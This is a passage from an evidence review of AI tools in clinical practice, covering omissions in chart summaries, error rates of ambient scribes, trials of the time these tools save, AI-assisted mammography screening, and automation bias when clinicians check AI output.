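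The doctor might still have prescribed a blood thinner after learning about the bleed. But he or she could also have told him to stop the ibuprofen, added a drug to protect his stomach, chosen a different blood thinner or asked a specialist first. Leaving out the bleed kept the doctor from considering those options, even though no treatment was recommended.

Suppose the tool had made the opposite mistake and listed a brain haemorrhage that never happened. A doctor about to prescribe a blood thinner would probably stop at that line, look for the original note and ask the patient about it. An omission is harder to catch because nothing in the text prompts the doctor to check. To find the missing bleed, the doctor has to ask the right question or read back through eight years of records.

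Automated checkers also have difficulty detecting omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave AI checkers pairs of consultation notes, one sound and one with a single planted fault. The eight checker designs scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the fault was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. The evidence about people is less clear. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as factual errors, but that result may not carry over to a record of several hundred notes, which no reviewer can remember in full.

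Even a summary that includes the bleed can push the decision either way. Both of these contain the same facts:

- Major gastrointestinal haemorrhage in 2018, with intensive care and four units of blood. Ulcer since healed, no further bleeding; was taking ibuprofen. Also has atrial fibrillation, high blood pressure and diabetes. Aged 78.
- Atrial fibrillation at 78, with high blood pressure and diabetes. Ulcer bleed in 2018 while taking ibuprofen, since healed, no further bleeding; intensive care and four units of blood at the time.

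A doctor who reads the first version might hold off on prescribing and refer him to a specialist. The second version makes the bleed look resolved, with a known cause, and the same doctor might prescribe that day. Checking either version against the record would reveal no mistakes.

### How often summaries and notes contain errors

Shah and colleagues' estimate of just over two errors per Stanford summary did not count omissions, which several other studies found to be the most common fault. Kahl and colleagues asked ten emergency and primary care physicians in San Diego to try Epic's tool on real records. In written comments on 147 summaries, the physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information five times. Another 27 comments were about the limit on how much text the tool could read. The tool ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023, and current models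 can read far more. However, the physicians could only report the omissions they noticed.

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still left out clinically meaningful information when summarising 25 hospital stays. Software flagged up to ten likely omissions in each summary, and two clinicians checked them against the notes. The summaries averaged 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions confirmed by at least one clinician.

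Physicians rate few of these errors as dangerous. In the Stanford pilot of emailed discharge drafts, which also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, they judged that 88 of 100 drafts had no potential for harm and one was likely to cause moderate harm, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). TechTarget reports that two independent investigators then examined that draft and found it posed no risk.

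*One note in three* (2026), by Fox, Markham and colleagues at the AI company Composo, is the most detailed recent audit of ambient scribes. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. One AI model searched the notes for possible errors, two models tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. This process upheld at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. A physician on the team agreed with 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 in another sample.

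The scribes had no patient records, and some errors were invented names and dates where a hospital's own system would have supplied the real ones. Excluding those errors, the rate was 24.8%. The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another note recorded a heart tracing as done when the patient still had to arrange it.

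These rates depend heavily on the grader. When Fox and colleagues changed how strict the reviewing models were, the share of sampled notes with a confirmed error ranged from 28% to 97%. The rates also depend on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study of 12,999 sentences that found inventions in 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. At that rate, a 30-sentence note would contain an average of 0.44 inventions. The study's reviewers considered 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment.

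### Whether a different summary changes the decision

The most direct test would be to give clinicians two accurate AI summaries of the same long record and compare what they prescribe. Nobody appears to have published such a test, although Goodman called for clinical studies of this kind in 2024.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) comes closest to testing this. Clinicians read AI summaries of patient cases and chose, among other things, whether the patient could manage at home or needed a visit. They were slightly less likely to recommend a visit when a summary kept more of the original wording (a correlation of −0.24). This should have made no difference if the summaries had all conveyed the important facts equally well. But the cases themselves may explain this weak correlation, since a simple complaint is easier to summarise faithfully and less likely to need a visit.

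In an intensive care study, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians to think aloud while they treated complex sepsis cases (sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection). The screens showed eight kinds of AI information. Some recommended a plan, but others only pointed out unusual features of the case or what other clinicians had done. Each kind influenced the physicians differently, for example by leading them to consider alternatives or to prefer a particular plan. So AI can affect a doctor's reasoning without recommending anything, although the study does not show how often a plain summary would change the treatment.

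In a more reassuring experiment, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) had eight physicians answer 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure (*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*). The physicians answered 88.1% correctly with the record alone and 86.7% when they also had an AI summary, which is not a significant difference. When they had the summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. That share fell to 27.6% for questions about reasons not to give a common heart drug, perhaps because the physicians were more careful about safety or because the summaries lacked the answer.

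The eight physicians answered questions about facts, not treatment decisions, and were too few to rule out a modest loss of accuracy. The summaries also followed a template that experts had written for heart failure, so the result suggests that AI can select facts well when someone has worked out in advance which ones matter.

### How clinicians' own summaries compare

Defenders of AI summaries can fairly reply that people also select and frame information. Referral letters, handovers and junior doctors' notes all leave some things out and put others first. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* notes that more than fifteen years of research has found that ordinary discharge reports are often incomplete or late. For their test of AI checkers, Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least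 one material discrepancy in every note. One note turned a remark that began "i think you've got a little contusion" into a definite diagnosis. The auditors were AI models working to a strict standard, but clinicians' notes are clearly an imperfect baseline.

The man with the old bleed might have fared no better without AI, because his doctor would not have read several hundred notes before a short appointment. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) found in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* that general practitioners took a median of seven minutes to read a record of only ten consultations.

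Direct comparisons of summaries by AI and clinicians give mixed results. Shemtob and colleagues had GPT-4 and general practitioners each summarise 70 simulated records in about 100 words. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared physicians' and AI summaries of 100 real hospital stays in San Francisco. In both studies, clinicians graded the summaries without being told who had written them.

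| Measure | AI | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per discharge summary, San Francisco | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential for harm per discharge summary (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Comprehensiveness of discharge summary (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Inaccuracies that graders identified in 70 summaries, Shemtob and colleagues | 11 | 12 |
| Overall rating (0 to 10), Shemtob and colleagues | 7.00 | 7.39 |

In the San Francisco study, the AI made more errors than the physicians, but its individual errors were no more harmful. Shemtob and colleagues found that GPT-4 was less likely than the general practitioners to omit important information, but it included much more that the graders considered superfluous. Their records were short and simulated, so they did not test whether AI can find one old fact among hundreds of notes.

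Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) added an editing step in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*. Junior doctors in New York had ten minutes to read each record and three to edit a summary, without knowing whether a physician or an AI had written it. Senior physicians then judged the edited AI summaries to be more complete than the edited physician summaries, but to contain more invented information. These comparisons do not show that AI omits more than people do. They all used models from 2024 or earlier, and a current model would probably do better.

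This reply weakens the case against AI summaries, but the first premise still fails in its strict form, because a human summary also shapes the decision. Human and AI summaries also differ in ways that an error count does not capture. A doctor can phone the colleague who wrote a referral letter and ask what else happened. One colleague's blind spot affects that colleague's patients, whereas Epic's tool used the same prompt at every site. Kahl and colleagues mention a summary that left out a woman's severe premenstrual disorder, although her medicines had been changed because of it, and the physician wondered whether the AI tended to overlook women's symptoms. One case cannot settle that, but if the tendency is real, it would recur wherever hospitals use the tool.

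### What links to the source can repair

Many summary tools now link each statement to the note it came from. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, call this a key feature because it helps busy clinicians find and verify a statement. Opening the link would expose the invented brain haemorrhage or the valve that changed from severe to moderate. The physicians in Verma and colleagues' experiment valued the references, but some disliked scrolling to the bottom of the summary to find them.

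Links don't help physicians find omissions, because there is no sentence to attach a link to. In the Stanford pilot, every statement had a link and physicians reported no citation errors, yet a quarter of the drafts they assessed lacked something. According to epocrates, many of these gaps arose because events happened after the overnight draft, results were outside the notes the AI read, or the AI failed to recognise details as important. Links don't help with order or emphasis either, since every statement in both versions of the ulcer history would pass a check against its linked source.

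Finding an omission takes a second search of the record. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in the notes clinicians would cover in their own summaries. For a new patient, the model picks the 100 highest-scoring sentences, a language model checks whether the AI summary covers each one, and the software shows the clinician any that are missing. This takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary. But the first model learned from clinicians' past summaries, so it may miss what they tended to leave out. It also reads only the notes from the current stay, so it would find a bleed from eight years ago only if somebody had mentioned it again in those notes.

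Fox and colleagues improved their AI checkers in a similar way, by having them list the facts from the consultation and look for each one in the note. The more sensitive of their two methods still caught only 36.9% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound ones.

A simpler remedy is a template with compulsory lines. For a patient who may need a blood thinner, the software would have to fill in "previous major bleeding" and state how far back it had searched. An entry such as "none found since 2023" would show the doctor that five of the past eight years were missing from the search. Somebody still has to choose the template's lines, which for a blood thinner means judging in advance which facts should affect the prescription.

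## How much time the division saves

A template with required lines makes gaps in a summary visible, but the doctor still has to read the lines and follow up the doubtful ones. The third premise, that AI frees clinicians' time, therefore holds only if the AI's output removes more work than it creates.

### The arithmetic of checking

For a single task, the sum is:

*net time saved = preparation time avoided − reading the AI's output − checking it against the record − correcting it*

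Suppose a doctor would otherwise spend 12 minutes going through a patient's record before an appointment. Reading the AI's summary takes 3 minutes and checking its main statements takes 4. Corrections take an average of half a minute, since most summaries need none and a few need several minutes. The doctor gains 4.5 minutes, but the result depends heavily on the checking:

| What the doctor checks | Calculation | Minutes saved |
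|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 − 3 | 9 |
| The main statements | 12 − 3 − 4 − 0.5 | 4.5 |
| The whole record | 12 − 3 − 12 − 0.5 | −3.5 |

A doctor who rereads the whole record would have been quicker without the summary. Checking and correcting the summaries would take up half of the 9 minutes, so a hospital that counts all 9 as saved cannot also assure patients that its doctors check the summaries.

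Michael Pfeffer, the chief information and digital officer of Stanford Health Care, believes physicians are not going to check every summary and citation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*. Yet Stanford tells physicians in its ChatEHR training to verify the tool's output.

The first term in the sum is easy to overestimate. A hurried doctor who would have skimmed the record for only 5 minutes loses 2.5 minutes by reading the summary and checking its main statements. The summary may still improve care if it includes something that skimming would have missed, but it doesn't save this doctor time.

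*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a study of simulated primary care visits, also found a gap between time avoided and time saved. Writing notes took up 36.3% of the visit without an ambient scribe and 11.2% with one, but clinicians also had to review and edit the drafts, and visits were not significantly shorter.

### Randomised trials of ambient scribes

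Two American university health systems have run randomised trials of AI scribes in ordinary clinics. In a two-month trial at UCLA, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, 2025) assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes.

With Nabla, the average time to write a note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. It also fell by 18 seconds in the control group, so the scribe probably saved about 23 seconds a note. EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* puts the equivalent figure for DAX at 5 seconds, which could easily be chance. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, saving 23 seconds a note comes to less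 than eight minutes.

Physicians used either scribe in only about a third of their visits, which dilutes these averages. The trial also does not establish that Nabla is the better product, because the plausible ranges for the two scribes overlap. Compared with usual care, the range for writing time was a 17.2% reduction to a 1.8% reduction with Nabla, and a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase with DAX.

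Both groups of scribe users reported less strain. On a 400-point scale of task load, DAX users improved by 39.9 points relative to the control group and Nabla users by 31.7, although the Nabla result narrowly missed statistical significance. DAX users felt this relief despite saving almost no time. Perhaps editing a note is less tiring than spending the same time writing one from scratch. The physicians also knew whether they had a scribe, and people who receive a tool they hoped for may answer a survey more favourably.

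*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a trial of a third product, Abridge, with 66 clinicians, mostly physicians, at the University of Wisconsin. The researchers randomly assigned them to three waves with different start times, so those still waiting served as a comparison group. After excluding a few extreme values caused by the way they had processed the computer logs, the researchers found that time spent in notes fell by 0.34 hours, or about 20 minutes, per eight-hour day.

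The share of Wisconsin clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. The medical news site Consultant360 reports that professional fulfilment, the trial's other main measure, did not increase significantly. The typical Wisconsin clinician used the scribe for 71% of notes, and this heavier use may explain part of the difference in time saved between the two trials.

Time in the note includes the time a clinician spends editing the draft, so these figures already account for any checking done there, but they do not measure how careful it was. A doctor who skims the draft will show a larger time saving in the logs than one who reads it closely. UCLA physicians said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often omissions or wrong pronouns.

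Observational studies are less reliable but cover many more clinicians. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, published by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues in April 2026, compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe at five academic centres with 6,772 who did not. Documentation time fell by 16 minutes per eight hours of scheduled patient care, about 10%. Total time in the electronic record fell by only 13.4 minutes. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have spent some of the saved time on other work in the record, including checking documentation for accuracy. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes on documentation, but only about a third of adopters used it that often. At four of the five centres, clinicians chose whether to adopt the scribe, so adopters may have differed from their colleagues in other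 ways.

Infosalus' *La IA ahorra tiempo a los médicos al redactar informes* describes a study of 902 physicians and more than 1.6 million visits at Beth Israel Lahey Health. Time spent on notes fell by 1.2 minutes per visit, and by 2.5 minutes among frequent users. However, the systematic review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* rates the certainty of the time savings as low, and its pooled estimate is compatible with either a large saving or an increase in time.

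Clinicians' impressions are a poor measure of the time saved. In a study at the University of California, San Francisco, 86.5% of physicians felt that the AI scribe had reduced their documentation time, but *AI scribes save more time for high-documenting physicians*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports no strong link between the time physicians thought they had saved and the savings recorded in the logs.

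### Chart summaries and drafted messages

The best test so far found that AI summaries saved almost no time, although in theory they should save more than scribes because AI is supposed to take over the reading of long records. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) describes a randomised trial of Epic's summary tool with 284 outpatient clinicians in 42 specialties. Over 90 days, the tool saved an average of 1.2 seconds per encounter.

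Low use explains much of the small time saving. The software generated 74,474 summaries automatically, and clinicians interacted with only 14.2% of them. The rate fell from 21.5% in the first month to 10.5% in the third. If each encounter had one summary, and only the summaries that clinicians used saved time, each summary they used still saved only about eight seconds.

More than half of users (57.1%) raised concerns about inaccurate information or the tool's limitations. Yesil Science infers that clinicians had to double-check every summary and preferred to read the chart themselves. That would be consistent with the figures, but they do not show how much checking anyone did. As in the UCLA trial, users reported a lower task load (by 27.4 points out of 400) but did not save a meaningful amount of time.

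The trial is weaker evidence about tools that doctors open to answer a specific question. The Stanford pathologists who found an old diagnosis through ChatEHR may have saved hours on that case, but such a gain would not be visible in an average over every routine appointment.

AI-drafted replies to patients have a similar problem. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* reports on an Epic drafting tool at Columbia University's medical centre. When clinicians used a draft, the reply went out 29.5% faster. But response times across all messages rose by 8.6% after the hospital introduced the tool. This is partly because clinicians have to review a draft and perhaps correct it, which takes effort even when they discard it. Clinicians may also have used the drafts mainly for simple requests, such as repeat prescriptions, which they would have answered quickly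 anyway.

Both percentages measure how long the patient waited, not how long the clinician worked. The tool did not meaningfully reduce after-hours work on messages, and that work increased for messages that arrived outside clinic hours. The researchers urge caution about the after-hours findings because the data were limited.

### Breast screening with fewer readings

The clearest large saving comes from a different division of work, tested in Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). In the country's standard breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, software sorted mammograms by risk to determine whether one radiologist or two would read each, and it also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading between April 2021 and December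 2022.

Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Standard screening needs 200 readings for every 100 women, and a 44% cut leaves 112. Since at least one radiologist read every mammogram, roughly 88 of the 100 women must have had one reader and 12 had two.

Saving this much time would be worth little if it led radiologists to miss cancers. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) therefore counted *interval cancers*. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one.

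| Measure | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of breast cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the difference in interval cancers was not. The trial was designed only to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with standard reading. It did so narrowly, since the data were compatible with anything from a 35% lower rate to an 18% higher one. Because the software both sorted the mammograms and helped radiologists read them, the trial cannot show how much each contributed to the better detection.

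MASAI avoids most of the checking problem because the AI removes a task instead of producing a draft that someone must verify. A radiologist still examines every mammogram, as the medical bodies would want, but nobody reviews the software's decision to send a particular mammogram to one reader instead of two. Requiring a radiologist to approve each of these decisions would cancel much of the time saved.

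### Where the saved time goes

Supporters of AI scribes often promise less work in the evenings, but the evidence is mixed. Rotenstein and colleagues found that work outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes, which could be due to chance, although some of their alternative analyses did show a significant fall. After the Wisconsin researchers excluded the highest 3% of observations, the remaining reduction was about 11 minutes a day and was not statistically significant. The Beth Israel Lahey physicians did no less documentation after hours. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites a study of 99 DAX users who spent about 46 seconds less per patient on documentation but more time in the record after hours.

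Other studies are more favourable. Bruce (2026), in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*, reports that after-hours work at the Philadelphia health system fell by up to 16.6%, which is the best result, not the average. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found less after-hours documentation at several health systems, and the share of participants with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. The study compared the same clinicians before and after they used the scribes, without a control group.

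I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025) reports that clinicians at a Massachusetts health system spent less time working in the evenings when AI drafted each note and a remote human scribe reviewed and finalised it. The clinicians saved time partly because the scribe checked the notes, so any estimate of the time saved should also account for the scribe's hours.

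Clinics could also use the time to see more patients. Rotenstein and colleagues found an increase of 0.49 visits a week per clinician, about one extra patient every two weeks, worth $167 a month in billing. None of the five centres had required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe. EMJ's *AI-Scribe Shows Major NHS Benefits* describes an evaluation at nine National Health Service sites in London that found far larger gains. Emergency departments saw 13.4% more patients per shift, and appointments overall were 8.2% shorter.

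The London clinicians also spent 23.5% more time in direct contact with patients. The most direct measurement of this kind of change comes from a small study in Singapore, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026), in which trained observers timed nine clinicians over 169 consultations. With the scribe, documentation took 4.5 minutes instead of 5.3, and the clinician's eye contact with the patient rose from 69.6% of the consultation to 77.1%. The total time per patient did not change significantly, so although patients may well value the extra attention, it does not shorten the waiting list.

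Some of the work passes to whoever reads the note next. Wong (2026) reports in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* that scribes modestly reduced writing time but made notes longer. Howden warns in *AI tools for doctors* (2026) that such "note bloat" can obscure important information. The next doctor must read more text or rely on another AI summary of it, and the logs of the first doctor's time do not include this extra work.

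Hospitals may find it easier to save money than doctors' time. As Wisconsin expanded its AI programme after the trial, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, and the cost of that service fell by $4.4 million.

### Findings that services cannot absorb

AI can also create work elsewhere in the hospital. In Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta discusses Dhruv Khullar's article on whether greater efficiency will reduce the need for health workers. Gupta points out that AI may shorten individual tasks while expanding care, because each extra abnormality it finds can lead to more tests and appointments.

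Hospital leaders made the same point from experience at an industry meeting. Jefferson Health developed AI to search a year's worth of MRI scans for signs of neurological disease, so that staff could call those patients back. Luis Taveras, its chief digital and information officer, said the team was not big enough to handle the results, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Sri Adusumalli, a cardiologist and the chief health information officer of Penn Medicine, described a similar bottleneck in heart care. When software detects a possible problem on a CT scan, the patient needs a heart ultrasound and then an appointment to act on the result, and may have to wait for each.

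Suppose software searches 10,000 stored scans and flags 300 people who each need a 45-minute heart ultrasound. That is 225 hours of scanning, or six weeks of full-time work for one technician, before any cardiologist has seen a result. If many of the flags are false alarms, people who are already ill will wait longer for little benefit to anyone.

The MASAI trial shows that screening can detect more cancers without causing more false alarms. ICT&health reports that an earlier analysis of the trial found a 29% increase in cancer detection, and that specificity in the final results was the same in both groups. The additional patients still need biopsies and treatment, but they have the cancers that screening is meant to find.

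Pfeffer advises estimating the extra demand a tool will create before introducing it. A hospital that wants AI to analyse heart ultrasounds would first work out how many more cardiologists it would need, then expand the services that receive the patients if the tool is good enough to justify it. AJMC quotes Gommers as saying that radiologists could use the time they save for other clinical tasks, which might shorten waits. But time saved in one place may not help in another. A family doctor who saves 20 minutes a day on notes cannot use that time to perform a heart ultrasound.

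## Whether clinicians catch the AI's errors

Saving a doctor's time is worthwhile only if the doctor still notices when the AI is wrong. The argument's fourth premise is that clinicians can check the AI's output and decide differently. In experiments they often fail to, and a reliable system can be harder to check than a poor one.

### Why checking is hard

Clinicians can err by following a wrong AI suggestion (automation bias) or by discounting a right one (automation neglect). Telling them to be more sceptical may reduce the bias, but it will probably increase the neglect. They need to judge when to be sceptical, which is much harder to teach.

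Clinicians may also miss errors because their attention fades. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns of *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones. If a system rarely errs, the people who check it may become less watchful (a *vigilance decrement*) and miss the few errors it makes.

If a doctor signs 20 AI-drafted notes a day and one in ten contains a serious error, she meets two a day and has good reason to read closely. If only one in 500 does, she will typically work for five weeks between errors, and each sound note makes close reading seem more like a waste of time. The more accurate AI makes far fewer errors, but she will probably catch a smaller share of them. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot if the developers have already fixed the obvious ones.

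AHRQ notes that people over-rely on automation most when they are busy or short of time, which is also when hospitals are most eager to introduce it. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, people also defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a scan in seconds, but a physician checking a fluent paragraph that argues for a diagnosis has to repeat much of the diagnostic reasoning.

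### Experiments with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard score for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. They then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

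| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the right score in fewer than half of the cases where the AI's advice was wrong. Sánchez cautions that these figures do not carry over to a clinic, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use and no patient depended on the answers. But the result is more troubling in one respect, because almost a third of the suggestions were wrong, which gave the readers plenty of opportunity to become suspicious.

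The problem may not be specific to AI. In another experiment Sánchez cites, physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. A defender of AI can fairly say that a confident senior colleague would also have misled them.

Experience protected readers more in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each group contributed only 30 such readings, so the study could have missed a modest effect on very experienced readers.

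An AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to mark a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. The study was small and its cases contained an unusually high number of AI errors, but it suggests that readers took the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing was there. A doctor may similarly assume that a patient has never had a condition because a chart summary does not mention it.

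Language models give advice in a more persuasive form. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

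Physicians who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations included planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice, so the drop in performance on the faulty cases alone was probably about twice as large. The averages also include physicians who ignored the AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted it.

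The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped, only that 20 hours of training were not enough to protect these physicians from the AI's errors. A current model would make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-4o, but the trial tested how physicians respond to mistakes, and there is little reason to think they would find a better-written mistake easier to reject.

### Lung scans in daily practice

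Experiments show participants an unnatural number of errors, and the participants know they are being studied. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers radiologists' ordinary work, using 117,063 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs, and the 389 radiologists who signed the reports. The hospital system introduced AI at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The software moved the scans it flagged to the top of the queue and displayed an alert, and the radiologist made the diagnosis.

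In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

The fall in rejections could mean that radiologists learned how much to trust the software, or that they stopped checking it properly. Suppose that 12 of every 100 AI alerts are false. A radiologist who rejects 30 must be dismissing at least 18 real clots, so rejecting only 12 would be an improvement. But if 30 of the 100 are false, a radiologist who rejects only 12 is accepting at least 18 false alerts, and those patients may receive blood thinners they don't need. The rejection rate would fall from 30% to 12% in both cases, so telling them apart requires someone to establish independently which patients had a clot.

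Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add a third possible explanation, that hospitals' incentives favour agreeing with the AI. A radiologist who wrongly overrules an alert may be harder to defend than one who accepts a false alarm. Patients' death rates were roughly unchanged after the AI was introduced, and so was the share of scans on which radiologists diagnosed a clot, at just over 10%. These figures are reassuring about gross harm, but a modest number of missed clots and false diagnoses could offset each other without changing them noticeably.

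Follow-up scans provide little evidence about who was right, because only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not detect, a radiologist and the AI both found no clot on 54% of the follow-up scans. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

Individual radiologists also varied widely around these averages. Some rejected half of the AI's positive findings and others accepted nearly all of them, so the strength of the human check depended on who was on duty. Among the radiologists who disagreed with the AI most, the rejection rate fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year and then rose to about 50% by the fifth. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some may have deferred too much at first and then gone back to judging more independently.

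A high rate of agreement with the AI is also a poor measure of careful checking. Radiologists who inspected about a quarter of the alerts, by moving the cursor over them, agreed with the AI most often, in 91% of positive cases. Those who inspected only 8% and those who inspected 45% both agreed in 81%, though the group that inspected least may have been ignoring the software while the group that inspected most was examining it closely. Fatigue had no obvious effect on how often radiologists disagreed with the AI. They rejected 18.5% of positive findings on day shifts and 15.4% on night shifts, a difference that could be due to chance.

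Other clinicians, like the 227 radiologists in Rajpurkar's study of chest X-rays, discount AI that is right. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), AI read each mammogram first and a radiologist second. The radiologists missed cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings, and in 13 of those the AI had correctly flagged it. The radiologist knew that the first reader was an AI in seven of these 13 readings, and the researchers had concealed this in the other six. The numbers are small, but they show no sign of prejudice against machines. Most of the lesions were small or subtle, and the radiologists may have judged them harmless.

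Software that only prepares information may sway doctors less. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial in real clinics of a chatbot that gathered patients' histories before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of physicians who received the chatbot's reports from the notes of those who did not, whether in history, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They take this as evidence that the physicians did not copy the AI's assessments. The finding is encouraging about automation bias, but the result would have been the same if the physicians had barely read the reports.

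### When review improves the result

Whether a human check is worth having depends on three rates:

- *e* is the AI's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong.
- *d* is the catch rate, the share of those errors that the clinician notices and corrects.
- *f* is the false-correction rate, the share of the AI's correct outputs that the clinician changes to something wrong.

After review, two kinds of error remain. The clinician misses some of the AI's errors, which make up *e*(1 − *d*) of all cases, and spoils some of its correct outputs, which make up (1 − *e*)*f*. So:

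*remaining error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f*

Without review, the error rate would be *e*. Review lowers this rate only if the errors it removes, *e·d*, outnumber those it adds, (1 − *e*)*f*. In the following two invented examples, each with 10,000 cases, the clinician wrongly changes 1% of the correct outputs.

| | AI wrong in 5% of cases, clinician catches 60% | AI wrong in 2% of cases, clinician catches 40% |
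|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 500 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 300 | 80 |
| Errors missed | 200 | 120 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 95 | 98 |
| Errors after review | 295 (2.95%) | 218 (2.18%) |

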